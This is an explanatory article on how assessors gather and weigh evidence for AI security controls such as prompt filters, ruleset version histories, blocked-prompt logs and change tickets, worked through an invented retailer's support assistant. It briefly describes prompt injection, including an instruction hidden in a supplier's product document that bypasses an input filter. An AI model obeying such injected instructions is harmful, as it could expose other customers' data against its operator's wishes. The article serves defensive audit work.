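# Audit evidence for AI security controls: configuration records, ruleset histories, blocked-prompt logs and incident files

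## What AI security controls are and how an assessor tests them

An AI security control is a measure that prevents, detects or limits attacks on an AI system or misuse of it. Some attackers use prompt injection, which means hiding instructions in text that a language model will read so that the model follows them instead of its operator's. Others try to get a chatbot to reveal confidential data. Organisations respond by screening the model's inputs and outputs, restricting the tools it may call, and watching for unusual behaviour. The AI security requirements of HITRUST, an organisation that certifies companies' information security, include input filtering, output filtering, the logging of inputs and outputs, and monitoring of data, models and configurations for suspicious changes.

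Filters do much of the screening. A filter is software that checks prompts or outputs and allows, blocks, changes or flags them. Vendors often sell it as a "guardrail". At any given time, it applies a ruleset, which is a specific set of rules, classifier versions, thresholds and actions.

An assessor, who may be an external auditor, a certification assessor, an internal auditor or a regulator, judges whether the controls work. Assessors are rarely present when an attack happens, so they work mostly from records. A written policy is the easiest record to produce, but it raises further questions. *Can Your AI Survive An Audit?* (2026), by the African law firm ENSafrica, gives the example of a policy that requires people to review high-risk AI outputs. An auditor will want to know who reviews them, which outputs the reviewers see, whether they record the review, and whether they can reject an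 output.

### The path of one prompt

From here on, the example is an invented retailer that runs a support assistant on its website, using a language model rented from an outside provider. In one calendar year, customers send the assistant 1,000,000 prompts, and the filter blocks 2,000 of them. Staff file 24 tickets for changes to the ruleset and open 6 incident files. An incident file is everything the organisation keeps about one security event: detection, timeline, preserved logs, cause, response and correction. That calendar year is the audit period, the time the assessor's opinion covers. The assessor arrives the following January.

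Suppose a customer asks where her parcel is and types in her order number and home address. The application ties the message to her account and session, and can log both with the time. The input filter then uses a classifier, a model that sorts text into categories, to score the prompt for signs of attack. The score falls below the threshold, so the filter lets the prompt through. It can log the score, the outcome and the ruleset version. If the score had reached the threshold, the event would have gone into the blocked-prompt log, the record of prompts that a filter stopped or flagged. That log may or may not include the customer's words.

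The application then combines the customer's prompt with the system prompt, which contains the retailer's standing instructions, and sends both to the model. The useful records at this point are the versions of the model and the system prompt. The model has no information about parcels, so it requests a tool call, here a query to the order database. Software outside the model checks whether the assistant has permission for that query. The application can log the request and the permission check, and the database can log the query separately, which gives the assessor two records to compare. The model drafts a reply from the query result. An output filter checks the draft for problems such as another customer's address, and can log the outcome separately. The reply reaches the customer, and the application can log its text and whether the exchange succeeded.

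TechTarget's *What CISOs need to know about AI audit logs*, a guide for heads of security, lists most of these items, along with details of who changed the model and when. It also recommends logging the model's reasoning, but an assessor should not rely heavily on that record, because a model's written explanation may not match what produced the output. Someone also has to switch the logging on and choose how much to keep. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, recommends in *C13 Monitoring, Logging & Anomaly Detection* that logs include details such as the filter's outcome and confidence score, but omit prompt and response text by default.

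Other records describe the controls themselves. A configuration record is a dated record of a control's settings, such as an exported settings file. The baseline is the approved configuration that staff compare later changes against. The ruleset version history lists each version of the ruleset and shows who changed what, when and why, and who approved it. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, advises auditors in *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) to request samples of prompt templates, configuration scripts, version-control logs and change tickets. It also advises them to confirm that the systems take their time from a central source. The assessor can work out which ruleset screened the parcel question only if the filter's clock agrees with the clock on the change records.

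### What counts as evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of US public companies, defines audit evidence in *AS 1105* as all the information an auditor uses to reach the conclusions behind an opinion. This includes information that contradicts management as well as information that supports it. AS 1105 governs financial audits and does not bind someone assessing a chatbot's filter, but its carefully defined terms work well for that assessment too.

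The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) is revising the international counterpart, ISA 500. It published *Proposed International Standard on Auditing 500 (Revised), Audit Evidence* (2026) in August, with comments due by 15 December 2026. The package, *Proposed Revisions for Audit Evidence & Risk Response*, includes a new definition of audit evidence for what the board calls "today's digital environment". The board's *Summary Work Plan for 2024-2027* (2026) schedules the final standards for the fourth quarter of 2027.

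Under AS 1105, evidence must be sufficient and appropriate. Sufficiency is the quantity of evidence. An auditor needs more evidence for a riskier control, and less corroboration when the evidence is better. Appropriateness is the quality of the evidence, which the PCAOB divides into relevance and reliability. Relevance depends partly on timing. A genuine screenshot of the retailer's filter settings from December has little bearing on whether the filter was running in March. Forty such screenshots would not help much, since more evidence of the same type cannot make up for poor quality.

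The reliability of evidence depends on where it came from and how the auditor got it. In general, evidence from a knowledgeable independent source is more reliable than evidence only from inside the company, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained second-hand. Originals are more reliable than copies or converted versions.

A record taken straight from a system usually outweighs an oral statement. Suppose a retailer's security engineer tells the assessor that its prompt filter was on all year. She could be honestly mistaken if a colleague switched it off one weekend and didn't tell her. She also has an interest in the control appearing to work. A log that the filter wrote at the time doesn't depend on her memory or candour, and a second assessor can check it. The PCAOB states that inquiry of company personnel, by itself, does not provide enough evidence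 to support a conclusion about a control's effectiveness.

If the engineer can edit the log, however, it is only about as reliable as her word. AS 1105 therefore requires auditors who use information produced by the company to test its accuracy and completeness, or to test the controls over them. The assessor might run the log query or watch an administrator run it, instead of accepting an emailed spreadsheet.

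Some records for AI systems also come from a vendor. The retailer might hand over a usage log that it received from its model provider. For financial audits, a new paragraph of AS 1105 covers outside information that the company provides to the auditor electronically. The auditor has to understand where the data came from and how the company received and handled it, and then test either the data for modifications or the controls over its handling. The amendment applies to fiscal years beginning on or after 15 December 2025, according to the PCAOB (2025). An assessor of AI controls would benefit from following the same rule.

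### Examine, interview, test

SP 800-53A, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) guide to assessing security and privacy controls, defines three assessment methods: examine, interview and test. NIST (2022) issued the current revision, and NIST (2025) updated it. Assessors examine something, such as a policy or a log, by reviewing or analysing it. They interview people by holding discussions with them, and one purpose NIST gives for this is to "lead to the location of evidence". They test a control by exercising it under specified conditions and comparing its actual behaviour with the expected behaviour.

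*Assessing Security Requirements for Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2024) adapts these procedures for organisations outside government that hold sensitive federal information. One procedure covers privileged accounts, which have administrator powers. The assessor determines whether the organisation has defined who may hold such accounts, whether the system restricts the accounts to those people, and whether the holders use ordinary accounts for work that doesn't need those powers. To do this, the assessor can examine account lists, settings and audit records, interview system administrators, and test the mechanism that enforces the limits.

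The retailer's assessor could test the limits on who can change the ruleset in the same way. The assessor would examine the list of people with that access and ask the security lead how approvals work. Then someone with an ordinary account would try to lower the filter's threshold, to see whether the system blocks the change.

The assessor marks each point "satisfied" or "other than satisfied". "Other than satisfied" may mean that the assessor found a fault. Ross and Pillitteri also allow it when the assessor could not get enough information to decide, so a missing log can count against the organisation.

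Examining a control is easily confused with testing it. For input filters, the Cloud Security Alliance wants auditors to ensure that the company regularly runs red-team exercises, which are deliberate attacks on the system, and uses the findings to improve the filter. An assessor who reads the red-team report is examining the filter, and tests it only by sending attack prompts or having someone send them under agreed conditions.

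### Design, operation and the audit period

A control has design effectiveness if it would do its job when working as described, and operating effectiveness if it worked as described throughout the audit period. A control can have one without the other. The retailer might have a well-designed rule against requests for other customers' orders but leave it off for three weeks in August. Or the rule might run all year but recognise such requests only in English, when many customers write in Spanish.

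The best-known reports built on this distinction are SOC 2 reports, which independent accountants issue on companies that provide services to other organisations. They cover controls relevant to security, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality or privacy. A Type 1 report gives the auditor's opinion on the design of the controls as of a specific date. A Type 2 report also covers their operating effectiveness over a period, commonly 12 months but anywhere from six to 18, according to *Type 1 vs. Type 2 SOC Reports* by the accounting firm Wolf and Company. Type 2 reports carry more weight with customers and business partners, according to *SOC 2 Type 1 vs Type 2* by KLR, another accounting firm. Wolf and Company suggests that anyone who receives a Type 1 report should ask why the audited company chose it. There can be a good reason, such as a recent merger that changed the controls.

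A table in *Comparison of SOC 1, SOC 2, and SOC for Cybersecurity Examinations* (2022), an appendix to a written statement by Blanco and Best on cybersecurity issues affecting health benefit plans, compares the parts of a Type 2 report with those of related reports. In a Type 2 report, management describes the system and asserts in writing that the controls were suitably designed and operated effectively throughout the period. The auditor gives an opinion on those assertions and describes the tests and their results. For an AI filter, the description of the tests deserves the closest reading because it can show whether the auditor sent prompts through the filter or only looked at its settings.

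The scope of a report also needs careful checking, because when a service company depends on another company, its management may choose the "carve-out" method, which leaves the other company's controls outside the examination. A vendor of support assistants could therefore have a clean Type 2 report that doesn't cover the model provider's controls. The retailer sells goods to the public, so it is more likely to receive SOC 2 reports from its vendors than to commission one on itself. Its own assessor still has to decide whether to report on controls at a single date or over a period.

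### Populations and samples

To give an opinion on a whole year, the assessor needs to know the population, which is the complete set of items of one kind from that year. The assessor then checks a part of it, called a sample, to judge the whole. For a Type 2 report, auditors select items at random from across the full period, as Wolf and Company's *SOC Report Testing Expectations for a Type 1 & Type 2 Report* explains. Some controls are recurring events. For example, a draft HITRUST requirement has organisations check at least monthly that their input and output filters are operating as expected. The population is then the year's checks, and the assessor picks some months and asks for evidence of the checks in each.

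AS 1105 lists three ways of choosing items to test. The auditor can test all of them, which suits the retailer's 6 incident files and is manageable for its 24 change tickets. Testing every item also suits checks a computer can run, such as whether each of the 2,000 blocked prompts carries a ruleset version. The auditor can also pick specific items because they look suspicious or have a history of error, or draw a sample. Picking suspicious items is often the quickest way to find problems, but the auditor cannot project the results to the whole population. If the assessor reads the ten strangest blocked prompts and finds three wrongly blocked, that result does not give an error rate for the other blocks.

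Sampling also depends on the population being complete. Even checking all 24 tickets would not reveal a ruleset change that an engineer made without filing one. To find such changes, the assessor has to start with the filter's version history and check that each change has a ticket.

### What is different about AI

Auditors developed these methods largely on controls with definite answers. An account is on the list of administrators or it is not, and one refused login is good evidence that the access control works. A filter's classifier produces a score, and a small change of wording can move an attack across the threshold, so one blocked attack is weak evidence that the filter will block the next. The test method is also harder to apply to a filter, because the assessor has to know the expected behaviour in advance. For a filter, that behaviour is a rate over many prompts, and someone has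 to choose both the prompts and the acceptable rate.

The systems also change over time. Auditors like to repeat a control's work independently, which AS 1105 calls reperformance. The retailer's assessor could take a prompt that the filter blocked in July and send it again in January. If it now gets through, the retailer may have changed the ruleset, a vendor may have replaced the model behind the classifier, or the July entry may be wrong. Unless somebody kept the July versions, the assessor may be unable to tell which. The Cloud Security Alliance has auditors interview staff about how they maintain assurance after a provider updates or retrains a model. A customer may not learn of the change, and ENSafrica warns that the information may be with a vendor whose contract has no audit clause suited to AI.

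A firewall log consists mostly of network addresses and port numbers, but a prompt log can hold anything that customers typed, including home addresses, card numbers and complaints about their health. An assessor can read a blocked prompt and judge whether the filter was right to stop it, but the personal information makes the log dangerous to keep and awkward to share, even for an audit. The Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines call for encryption, restricted access and a record of everyone who opens such logs. They also call for developers to have no standing access to production user logs without approval and a business reason.

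Assessors of AI controls and the bodies that write their standards weigh these difficulties differently. Some consider approved documents and exported settings sufficient. Others want records that cover the whole audit period, or care most that records are hard to alter. Others give priority to the privacy of the people whose words are in the logs, and want the records to hold as little personal data as possible. Many assessors combine these views.

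## The view that documents and configuration records are enough

On this view, an assessor must check that an organisation has decided how to protect its AI system and that the system's settings match the decision. The retailer's evidence would be an approved policy on prompt filtering, a risk assessment, a named owner for the filter, and an exported settings file showing that the filter is on. The assessor could read all of this in a day or two without opening any customer messages.

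Relying on documents and configuration records protects customers' privacy, because the assessor doesn't need copies of their messages. A settings file contains thresholds and category names, so a thief who stole the assessor's copy would learn something about the filter but nothing about the customers. Documents are also easier to compare across firms. If two vendors of support assistants answer the same list of requirements, the retailer can put their answers side by side. It would learn little from comparing their blocked-prompt logs, because the vendors have different customers and set their thresholds differently.

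Regulators ask for documents too. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, lists evidence for AI audits that includes security policies, risk registers, firewall rules and records of how the organisation decided on trade-offs. It also lists penetration test reports and a breach log, so the evidence goes beyond statements of intent.

The best argument for relying on settings comes from financial auditing. A clerk who checks orders by hand may skip the check on a busy day, but software applies the same setting every time until someone changes it. For this reason, the PCAOB's standard on auditing internal control, AS 2201, lets an auditor who has tested a fully automated control rely on it in later years without repeating the test. The auditor must still verify that the control hasn't changed and that the company's controls over program changes, access and computer operations still work.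 By the same reasoning, if the retailer's threshold was 0.80 in January and nobody could change it without approval, it was probably 0.80 in August. This reasoning applies only if somebody has tested the filter at least once.

### ISO/IEC 42001

The best-known certificate for AI governance is based on ISO/IEC 42001, an international management-system standard published in December 2023. It sets requirements for how an organisation runs its AI work, but no performance level for any particular system.

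The organisation first defines which activities the management system covers. It assesses the risks of its AI systems and chooses controls to deal with them. It then compares its choices with the 38 controls in Annex A of the standard and writes a "statement of applicability" explaining which controls it has included and left out. It must then audit itself, report the results to senior management and correct any problems. An outside certification body reviews the documents, then checks on site or remotely that the organisation follows them. The certification body carries out a smaller audit each year and a full one after three years.

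A certification auditor therefore interviews staff and samples records as well as reading policies, but mainly to find out whether the organisation manages its AI systems as it has promised to. A company could conform fully to the standard and still have a mediocre filter.

Control A.6.2.8 requires the organisation to determine at which phases of an AI system's life cycle it should keep event logs, and at a minimum it must keep them while the system is in use. The guidance in Annex B suggests recording details such as the date and time of each use, the data the system worked on, and outputs outside the intended range. The retention period depends on the organisation's needs, its own policies and the law. Two certified retailers could both satisfy A.6.2.8 even if one logs only the time and outcome of each prompt and the other keeps the full text. An assessor who receives the certificate should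 also ask for the statement of applicability and the logging decision, and check that the certificate's scope includes the support assistant.

### AIUC-1

AIUC-1 is a privately run standard for AI agents, created by the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC). Agents are systems that pursue a goal by taking actions such as calling tools. The retailer's assistant is a simple agent, since it queries the order database. In *What is AIUC-1?*, Sigman (2026) writes that AIUC-1 focuses on a specific deployment, while ISO/IEC 42001 covers a whole organisation. Sigman works for Schellman, which audits companies against AIUC-1 and so has an interest in its success.

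The standard has six parts: data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability, and society. Certification usually takes four to eight weeks, according to Sigman. The company and AIUC decide which agents to include, gather policies and technical documents, and fix any gaps. AIUC then tests the agents against attacks and other failures, and an auditor reviews the evidence. The certificate is therefore based on more than documents, although they make up much of the evidence for individual controls.

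*AIUC-1*, an anonymous wiki page on ai-era.pages.dev, divides that evidence into legal, technical, operational and third-party categories. The page also quotes AIUC's promise to update the standard every quarter, so the date of any description of it matters.

As of April 2026, the requirement for real-time input filtering, B005, was optional, according to myctrl.tools' *Implement real-time input filtering*, a page in a catalogue of controls. A customer therefore can't assume from the certificate alone that anyone assessed an input filter. Within each requirement, AIUC-1 labels evidence "core" if it should be there and "supplemental" if it may be. The evidence for B005 included these items:

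- B005.1, core, covers the filter's settings: the rules, the action for flagged content, and thresholds based on the category and severity of the risk. The typical evidence is a screenshot of a dashboard, a configuration file or code.
- B005.2, supplemental, is a document explaining the approach, including why the company chose its tools and thresholds.
- B005.3, supplemental, covers warnings to users whose prompts the filter blocks. The typical evidence is a screenshot of the message.

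A log of flagged prompts was also supplemental. Of these items, B005.2 may deserve a higher status. An assessor who knows only that the threshold is 0.80 can't tell whether it is sensible. The explanation might record that a threshold of 0.60 caught a few more attacks in testing but also blocked many ordinary questions about refunds. The assessor could then begin to judge the filter's design.

Logging had a stronger position because the requirement to log model activity, E015, was mandatory. myctrl.tools' *Log model activity* lists two core items under it. E015.1 covers the logging set-up, which should capture inputs, processing steps, outputs and details such as timestamps. E015.2 covers storage, including retention periods, access controls and the removal of sensitive data. Screenshots are again the typical evidence for both, though for E015.1 they may show example log entries as well as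 code or settings. A screenshot of a 90-day deletion rule is good evidence that someone set the rule, but weaker evidence that the system deleted any data.

AIUC-1 has since renumbered some requirements. AERF (2026), a draft format for signed records of agents' actions, comes with a May 2026 mapping to AIUC-1. In that mapping, E015.2 covers agent logging, and log integrity has moved from E015.3 to E015.4. E015.3 probably now covers log storage. An assessor who cites AIUC-1 should give the requirement's name and number and the quarter of the edition, and should check whether B005 is still optional.

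### What a good configuration record contains

A configuration record should let a stranger work out what the filter would have done with a given prompt at the time of the export. The retailer's might look like this:

| Item | Example entry | Use to the assessor |
|---|---|---|
| System and environment | Support assistant, live website | Rules out a test copy with stricter settings |
| Model and system prompt | Provider's model version, system prompt 12 | Identifies what the filter was protecting |
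| Filter | Classifier 4.2, ruleset 18 | Scores from different classifiers may not be comparable |
| Thresholds | Prompt injection 0.80, requests for others' data 0.70 | Shows how sensitive the filter is to each risk |
| Action for each category | Block injection, flag abusive language | Separates stopping a prompt from merely noting it |
| Exceptions | Two staff test accounts skip the filter until 31 January | Reveals traffic that the filter doesn't check |
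| Behaviour on failure | Refuse the prompt if the classifier gives no score within two seconds | Shows what happens during an outage |
| Export | 14 January, 10:40 UTC, by a named administrator | Fixes the moment and the person to ask |

The AIUC-1 evidence for B005.1 covers the rules, thresholds and actions, but the exceptions and what happens when the filter fails can matter as much. When a classifier crashes or responds too slowly, some filters "fail closed" and refuse the prompt. Others "fail open" and let it through, since a shop may prefer an unprotected assistant to one that doesn't answer. The thresholds don't show which of these a filter does. Suppose the retailer's filter fails open and the classifier times out on 0.5% of the year's 1,000,000 prompts. The model then receives 5,000 unscreened prompts, more than twice as many as the filter blocked.

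The record is also useful after an incident. In a submission to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, AIUC suggests classifying AI incidents partly by the affected configuration and the providers it depends on. Investigators can't do that reliably if the only surviving record is a dashboard screenshot that shows only half the settings.

### Screenshot, exported file or live query

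A screenshot is quick to make and easy to understand. It is reasonable evidence for B005.3, which concerns what the customer sees. It is much weaker evidence of the filter's settings, because it may show a test environment or a change that the administrator typed but never saved. Anyone can also edit the text of a web page in their own browser before taking the screenshot, without special software and without leaving a trace in the image.

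An exported file usually contains all the settings, including those on pages nobody photographed. The assessor can search it and have a computer compare it line by line with the baseline, which might reveal an unapproved exception for two test accounts. But the file is often plain text, which an administrator can edit before sending it. A hash, a short code computed from the file's contents, lets the assessor detect changes made after the hash was computed, but not earlier ones.

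In a live query, the assessor chooses the settings and watches an administrator retrieve them from the running system, so the organisation has much less opportunity to tidy up the result. The assessor should still check the account name and system address on the screen, since a live query of a test system is no better than a screenshot of one. A live query also takes more staff time, and a second assessor has nothing to review unless someone saves the output.

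The sensible compromise is for the auditor to watch the administrator make the export and to take the file away immediately. This fits the PCAOB's preference for evidence the auditor obtains directly, and adds perhaps half an hour to the assessment. I would accept less only for low-risk systems.

### Where documents stop

HITRUST's scoring model helps show how much this evidence can establish. It scores a requirement at up to five levels: policy, procedure, implemented, measured and managed. One of HITRUST's requirements for AI systems covers logging, including the time of each input, the user account, the origin of the request, the exact output and the model version.

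At the policy level, the assessor checks whether the organisation has a policy that covers each element. At the procedure level, the assessor looks for the steps staff follow to carry out the policy. HITRUST allows for both written and undocumented policies and procedures. At the implemented level, the assessor checks whether the system logs each element. To reach the measured level, the retailer would have to check its own logging, for example by counting each month how many entries lack a model version. It would reach the managed level by fixing the cause of the missing versions.

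Documents can be enough to assess the policy and procedure levels. A configuration record helps with the implemented level, because it shows that someone switched logging on, but the assessor also needs to see log entries. The measured and managed levels depend on repeated checks and corrections, which no single export can show. HITRUST's most thorough assessment, the r2, has given 15 points out of 100 to policy, 20 to procedure, 40 to implemented, 10 to measured and 15 to managed. An organization with full marks for policy and procedure but none for the other levels would therefore score 35.

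### Changed settings, bypassed filters and stale thresholds

An export is out of date as soon as someone changes a setting. The retailer's staff filed 24 tickets for ruleset changes in the year, about one every 15 days, so a single export in January would probably not have described the filter for long. Defenders of configuration records can reply that a computer could export the settings every night and raise an alert when they differ from the baseline. This is a good and inexpensive solution, but a year of nightly exports is already evidence of the control over time.

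Traffic can also go around a correctly configured filter. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, warns that organisations often rigorously check what users type but barely check tool outputs, retrieved content or messages between agents. Suppose the retailer's assistant looks up answers in a store of product documents, and a supplier hides an instruction in one of them. An input filter that screens only customers' messages would miss it. *User/App/Model Firewalling/Filtering*, guidance from FINOS, an open-source foundation for the finance industry, points out that many such stores hold documents as embeddings, lists of numbers that represent the meaning of the text, which traditional security tools can't readily inspect. FINOS therefore stresses filtering the documents before they go into the store.

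More documents can partly address this objection. A data-flow diagram shows which inputs should pass through a filter, and access settings can show that only the filter's account holds the key to the model. But an engineer may have a second key that appears in neither. The assessor could look for one by comparing the filter's records with the model provider's usage log, allowing for customer prompts that lead to several calls to the model.

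A setting can also become less effective without being changed. AWS lists treating guardrails as a "one-time configuration" among common mistakes, because thresholds and banned topics become less suitable as attacks change. The analogy with financial auditing is weakest here, because a control that rejects invoices without a purchase order does much the same task every year, whereas a filter has to stop people who are looking for wording that gets past it. Proof that nobody changed the threshold for a year might even be a reason for concern.

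### Fabricated evidence

Someone can also fabricate the documents. In March 2026 an anonymous writer called DeepDelver, who claimed to be a former customer, accused Delve, a start-up that sells compliance automation software, of doing this. According to IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), the writer alleged that Delve fabricated evidence for SOC 2 and for ISO 27001, an information security standard, and sent customers to audit firms that approved reports without proper scrutiny. The writer also alleged that Delve produced identical audit reports, according to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*. The Tech's *Delve, AI start-up founded by MIT dropouts, accused of fraud* (2026) reported that Y Combinator, a start-up accelerator that had backed Delve, removed the company from its directory.

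Delve denies the allegations. Inc. reported that the company attributed the similarities between reports to standard industry templates. Delve has also said that independent auditors are responsible for the final opinions. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a malicious actor who, he said, had bought the service under false pretences and taken internal data, according to a statement quoted in Hindustan Times' *Indian-origin founder breaks silence on allegations against startup Delve*. The company said that the posts relied on fabricated claims and "cherry-picked screenshots", and ignored its more than 600 automated tests. Kaushik admitted that Delve "grew too fast and fell short of our own standard", and offered customers free repeat audits and penetration tests.

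The allegations are unproven and concern general security compliance rather than AI filters, but any assessor should still plan for the risk they describe. When one supplier provides the policy templates, collects the screenshots and introduces the auditor, several people may handle a false document without any of them looking at the system it describes. IANS notes that companies relying on flawed certifications may bear the legal consequences.

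Fabricating a year of filter logs is harder than faking a screenshot, which takes a minute, because the logs have to agree with the database's logs, the change tickets and the provider's bills. Defenders of documents can still fairly point out that people can fabricate logs, and that a SOC 2 Type 2 report is supposed to cover a control's operation over months. An assessor who relies mainly on documents can make fabrication harder by retrieving a few settings directly, choosing them without notice, and checking them against a record that the organisation's compliance supplier doesn't control.

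## The view that evidence must show controls operating over time

Settings that an assessor retrieves without notice are hard to fake, but they show how the filter is configured only at the moment of retrieval. If the retailer's threshold for prompt injection is 0.80 in January, it could have been 0.95 the previous March. Assessors who take this view therefore want a record of every change during the audit period, and proof of which ruleset the filter applied at any given moment.

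A year of nightly configuration exports comes close to showing a control operating over time. But if an engineer raised the threshold at nine in the morning and restored it at five, the exports from the nights before and after would show the same threshold. Deployment software can log each release as it happens, so it would record both changes.

The PCAOB allows auditors to rely on an earlier test of an automated control. Auditors who do so also need this evidence, because one export can't show that the control hasn't changed since the test.

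### Finding every change

The Cloud Security Alliance describes a procedure for this in the auditing guidelines to its AI Controls Matrix, a catalogue of security controls for AI systems. The guidelines for version 1.1 came out in June 2026, with an edition for companies that use AI services, such as the retailer. Controls for change management and configuration management have the prefix CCC.

CCC-02, which covers the testing and approval of changes, applies only to customers who can change something themselves, such as the configuration. The retailer sets its own rules and thresholds, so the control applies to it. A shop that bought an assistant with a fixed filter would be exempt, and its assessor would depend on the vendor's records.

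The auditor first interviews the people who run the change process, then collects the full set of change records and resolves any missing or inconsistent data. The auditor then tests a representative sample, or uses automated tools to test the full set. For each change tested, the auditor verifies that staff recorded, tested, approved and released it according to the company's standards. The Cloud Security Alliance also suggests considering whether the testing requirements were adequate and whether anyone checked the system after the release.

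Completeness is the hardest part, because the tickets cover only the changes that somebody reported. Under CCC-03, auditors can draw changes from version-control repositories, model registries and deployment pipeline logs, as well as ticketing systems. A deployment pipeline, the software that moves a new version into live use, can log a release whether or not a ticket exists, so the assessor should use the deployment record as the population.

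Even the deployment record may be incomplete, because some filters have a web console where an administrator can edit a threshold without going through the pipeline. Under CCC-04, the auditor obtains a list of every account that can make changes and reviews the script that produced the list in case it left any out. The retailer's list might contain four engineers and an account that the pipeline uses. The assessor would then ask whether the engineers can reach the console and, if they can, add the console's log to the population.

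### What belongs to the baseline

An assessor also needs to know which changes count. For CCC-06, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check that the company has defined its baseline to include the following items where they apply:

- the AI service, vendor and model version
- prompt templates and system instructions, if the company manages them centrally
- access rights and roles
- integrations and data connectors
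- guardrail and content-filtering settings
- logging and monitoring settings
- deployment and environment settings under the customer's control

The list rightly covers more than the ruleset. An engineer can weaken the protection without touching the filter, for example by deleting the system prompt's instruction never to discuss other customers' orders. Logging settings need particular care because switching off the log for an afternoon also removes most of the evidence of what happened during that time.

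The company must also identify what is out of scope. The assessor should read these exclusions before counting anything, because a company can improve its results by defining the baseline narrowly. If the retailer left out system prompts, staff could rewrite them every week without a ticket, and the assessor would still find a ticket for every baseline change.

For high-impact changes, such as those to access, connectors or guardrails, the auditor checks that the company separates duties or requires specific authorisation. The engineer who lowers the retailer's protection should not also approve the change. The company should review the baseline at least once a year and after significant changes.

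### What a ruleset version history contains

A good history lets the assessor reconstruct each ruleset and the decision behind it. The table shows two entries from the retailer's year, the first for an ordinary change and the second for a change nobody approved.

| Field | Change of 12 February | Change of 9 March |
|---|---|---|
| Version identifier | 7c1e90 | b204fa |
| Difference from previous version | Adds a rule against requests in Spanish for other customers' orders | Raises the prompt-injection threshold from 0.80 to 0.95 |
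| Author | Filter engineer | Support engineer |
| Approver | Security lead, 11 February | None |
| Reason | Existing rule worked only in English (ticket 3) | None |
| Test result | Blocked 46 of 50 such requests and 1 of 500 ordinary questions | None |
| Release | 12 February, 09:30 UTC | 9 March, 16:20 UTC |
| Rollback or replacement | Replaced 26 February, 10:15 UTC | Replaced 29 March, 09:40 UTC |

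Software can fill in the identifier, what changed, the author and the times. People have to enter the approver, the reason and often the test result, so these fields are the most likely to be empty. An assessor needs them to decide whether the organisation controlled the change or only recorded it.

The identifier should be a hash of the complete ruleset. The January export gave the version as "ruleset 18", but the retailer's staff raise that number only for major revisions, so several different rulesets may have carried it. A hash changes whenever anyone alters even a single threshold. The filter should compute the hash from the rules it has loaded, since an identifier typed into a settings file can stay the same after somebody edits the rules.

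The difference between ruleset versions matters because it may include changes the approver did not agree to. If a ticket authorises a new rule and the difference also includes a higher threshold, the ticket does not show approval for the higher threshold.

A rollback returns the system to an earlier version after an error or security problem. It needs its own entry because it changes which rules are in force. For CCC-09, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors check how the company defines a "known good state", whether it archives the files needed to restore one, and whether it has tested the restoration. If the archive includes the old classifier, the assessor can use it to reproduce the filter's past decisions.

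### Linking each decision to its rules

An assessor can work out which ruleset was in force from release times if each release applies to all traffic at once. For a prompt sent at 14:00 on 15 March, it would be the last release before that time, b204fa. But companies often release a new version to a small share of traffic first and extend it if nothing goes wrong, so different rules may apply to two customers' prompts sent in the same second.

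A ruleset identifier in each log entry removes the ambiguity. If the entry for that prompt records a prompt-injection score of 0.88, the outcome "allowed" and the ruleset b204fa, the assessor can look up b204fa, find a threshold of 0.95 and conclude that the filter worked as configured. The filter would have blocked the prompt under the approved threshold of 0.80.

A computer can repeat this comparison for all 1,000,000 prompts. For each log entry, it looks up the thresholds and actions for that entry's ruleset, uses the scores to work out the expected outcome, and compares that with the logged outcome. The comparison doesn't require customer messages, but the retailer has to log scores for allowed prompts as well as blocked ones. It also can't show whether the classifier's scores were right.

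An auditor can also use the identifiers to check whether the deployment record is complete. If the retailer began the year with one ruleset and released 25 new ones, the logs should contain at most 26 different identifiers. A 27th would mean that somebody had changed the filter by a route the deployment record doesn't cover. Fewer than 26 could be harmless, for example if staff withdrew a version before any customer wrote in. This assumes that nobody has edited the history or the logs.

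### Twenty-four tickets and twenty-five changes

The retailer's staff gave the assessor 24 tickets, and the deployment record contains 25 changes. There may be just one change without a ticket, but there could also be two changes without tickets and one ticket that led to no change. Such mismatches could exist even if the totals were equal, so the assessor has to match the individual tickets and changes.

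The assessor starts from the tickets and looks for a release that matches each approved request. This check finds approved changes that never reached the live system. If staff had approved a new rule in June and forgotten to release it, the retailer would have believed for months that it had a protection it lacked. In this case, all 24 tickets lead to a release, and the changes in those releases match what the security lead approved.

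The assessor then looks for a ticket for each of the 25 releases and finds one for all but the release of 9 March.

A pipeline sometimes releases the same ruleset twice after a technical fault, but the hash would then be unchanged, and here it is new. One ticket can cover two releases, but none of the 24 tickets mentions the prompt-injection threshold. The engineer says the filter was blocking customers with ordinary complaints about refunds during a sale, so she raised the threshold and meant to file a ticket later. The next approved release, on 29 March, replaced the whole ruleset and restored the threshold to 0.80. Her account may well be true, but if the retailer writes a ticket now, its creation date will be in January, and it will document the change without showing that anyone approved it at the time.

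The higher threshold was in force for nearly 20 days, during which customers sent about 54,000 prompts. The assessor searches the log from those days for prompts with a prompt-injection score of at least 0.80 but below 0.95 and finds 41 that the filter allowed. Someone at the retailer should read them and check whether any led the assistant to retrieve another customer's order.

The assessor can now conclude that the retailer can account for its ruleset throughout the year, and that the approved threshold was in force for about 345 of the 365 days. Change control failed for one of 25 changes, and this figure has no sampling error because it covers every change. The more serious finding is a design weakness that let the pipeline accept a release without an approval. That weakness may have existed all year, even if only one person used it. The remedy is to have the pipeline refuse any release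 that lacks an approved ticket, with a separate route for emergencies.

None of this shows that the filter was good at stopping attacks on the other 345 days. The security lead could have approved 24 poor rulesets, and all of them would have passed the trace.

### Whether anyone noticed

CCC-07 requires measures that detect departures from the baseline and notify someone. The assessor can use the change of 9 March to test them. A comparison of the live settings with the approved ones should have raised an alert that evening, and the assessor can ask who received it and what they did. If there was no alert, both the approval and the detection failed.

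Without such a change, a year with no alerts could mean either that the settings never strayed or that the alert never worked. The Cloud Security Alliance advises controlled tests, in which the auditor simulates problems and checks that the monitoring detects them quickly enough and notifies the right people. Most of its examples concern poor answers and unhappy users. For a filter, the assessor should add a simpler test by having an administrator change a threshold in a copy of the system and timing the alert.

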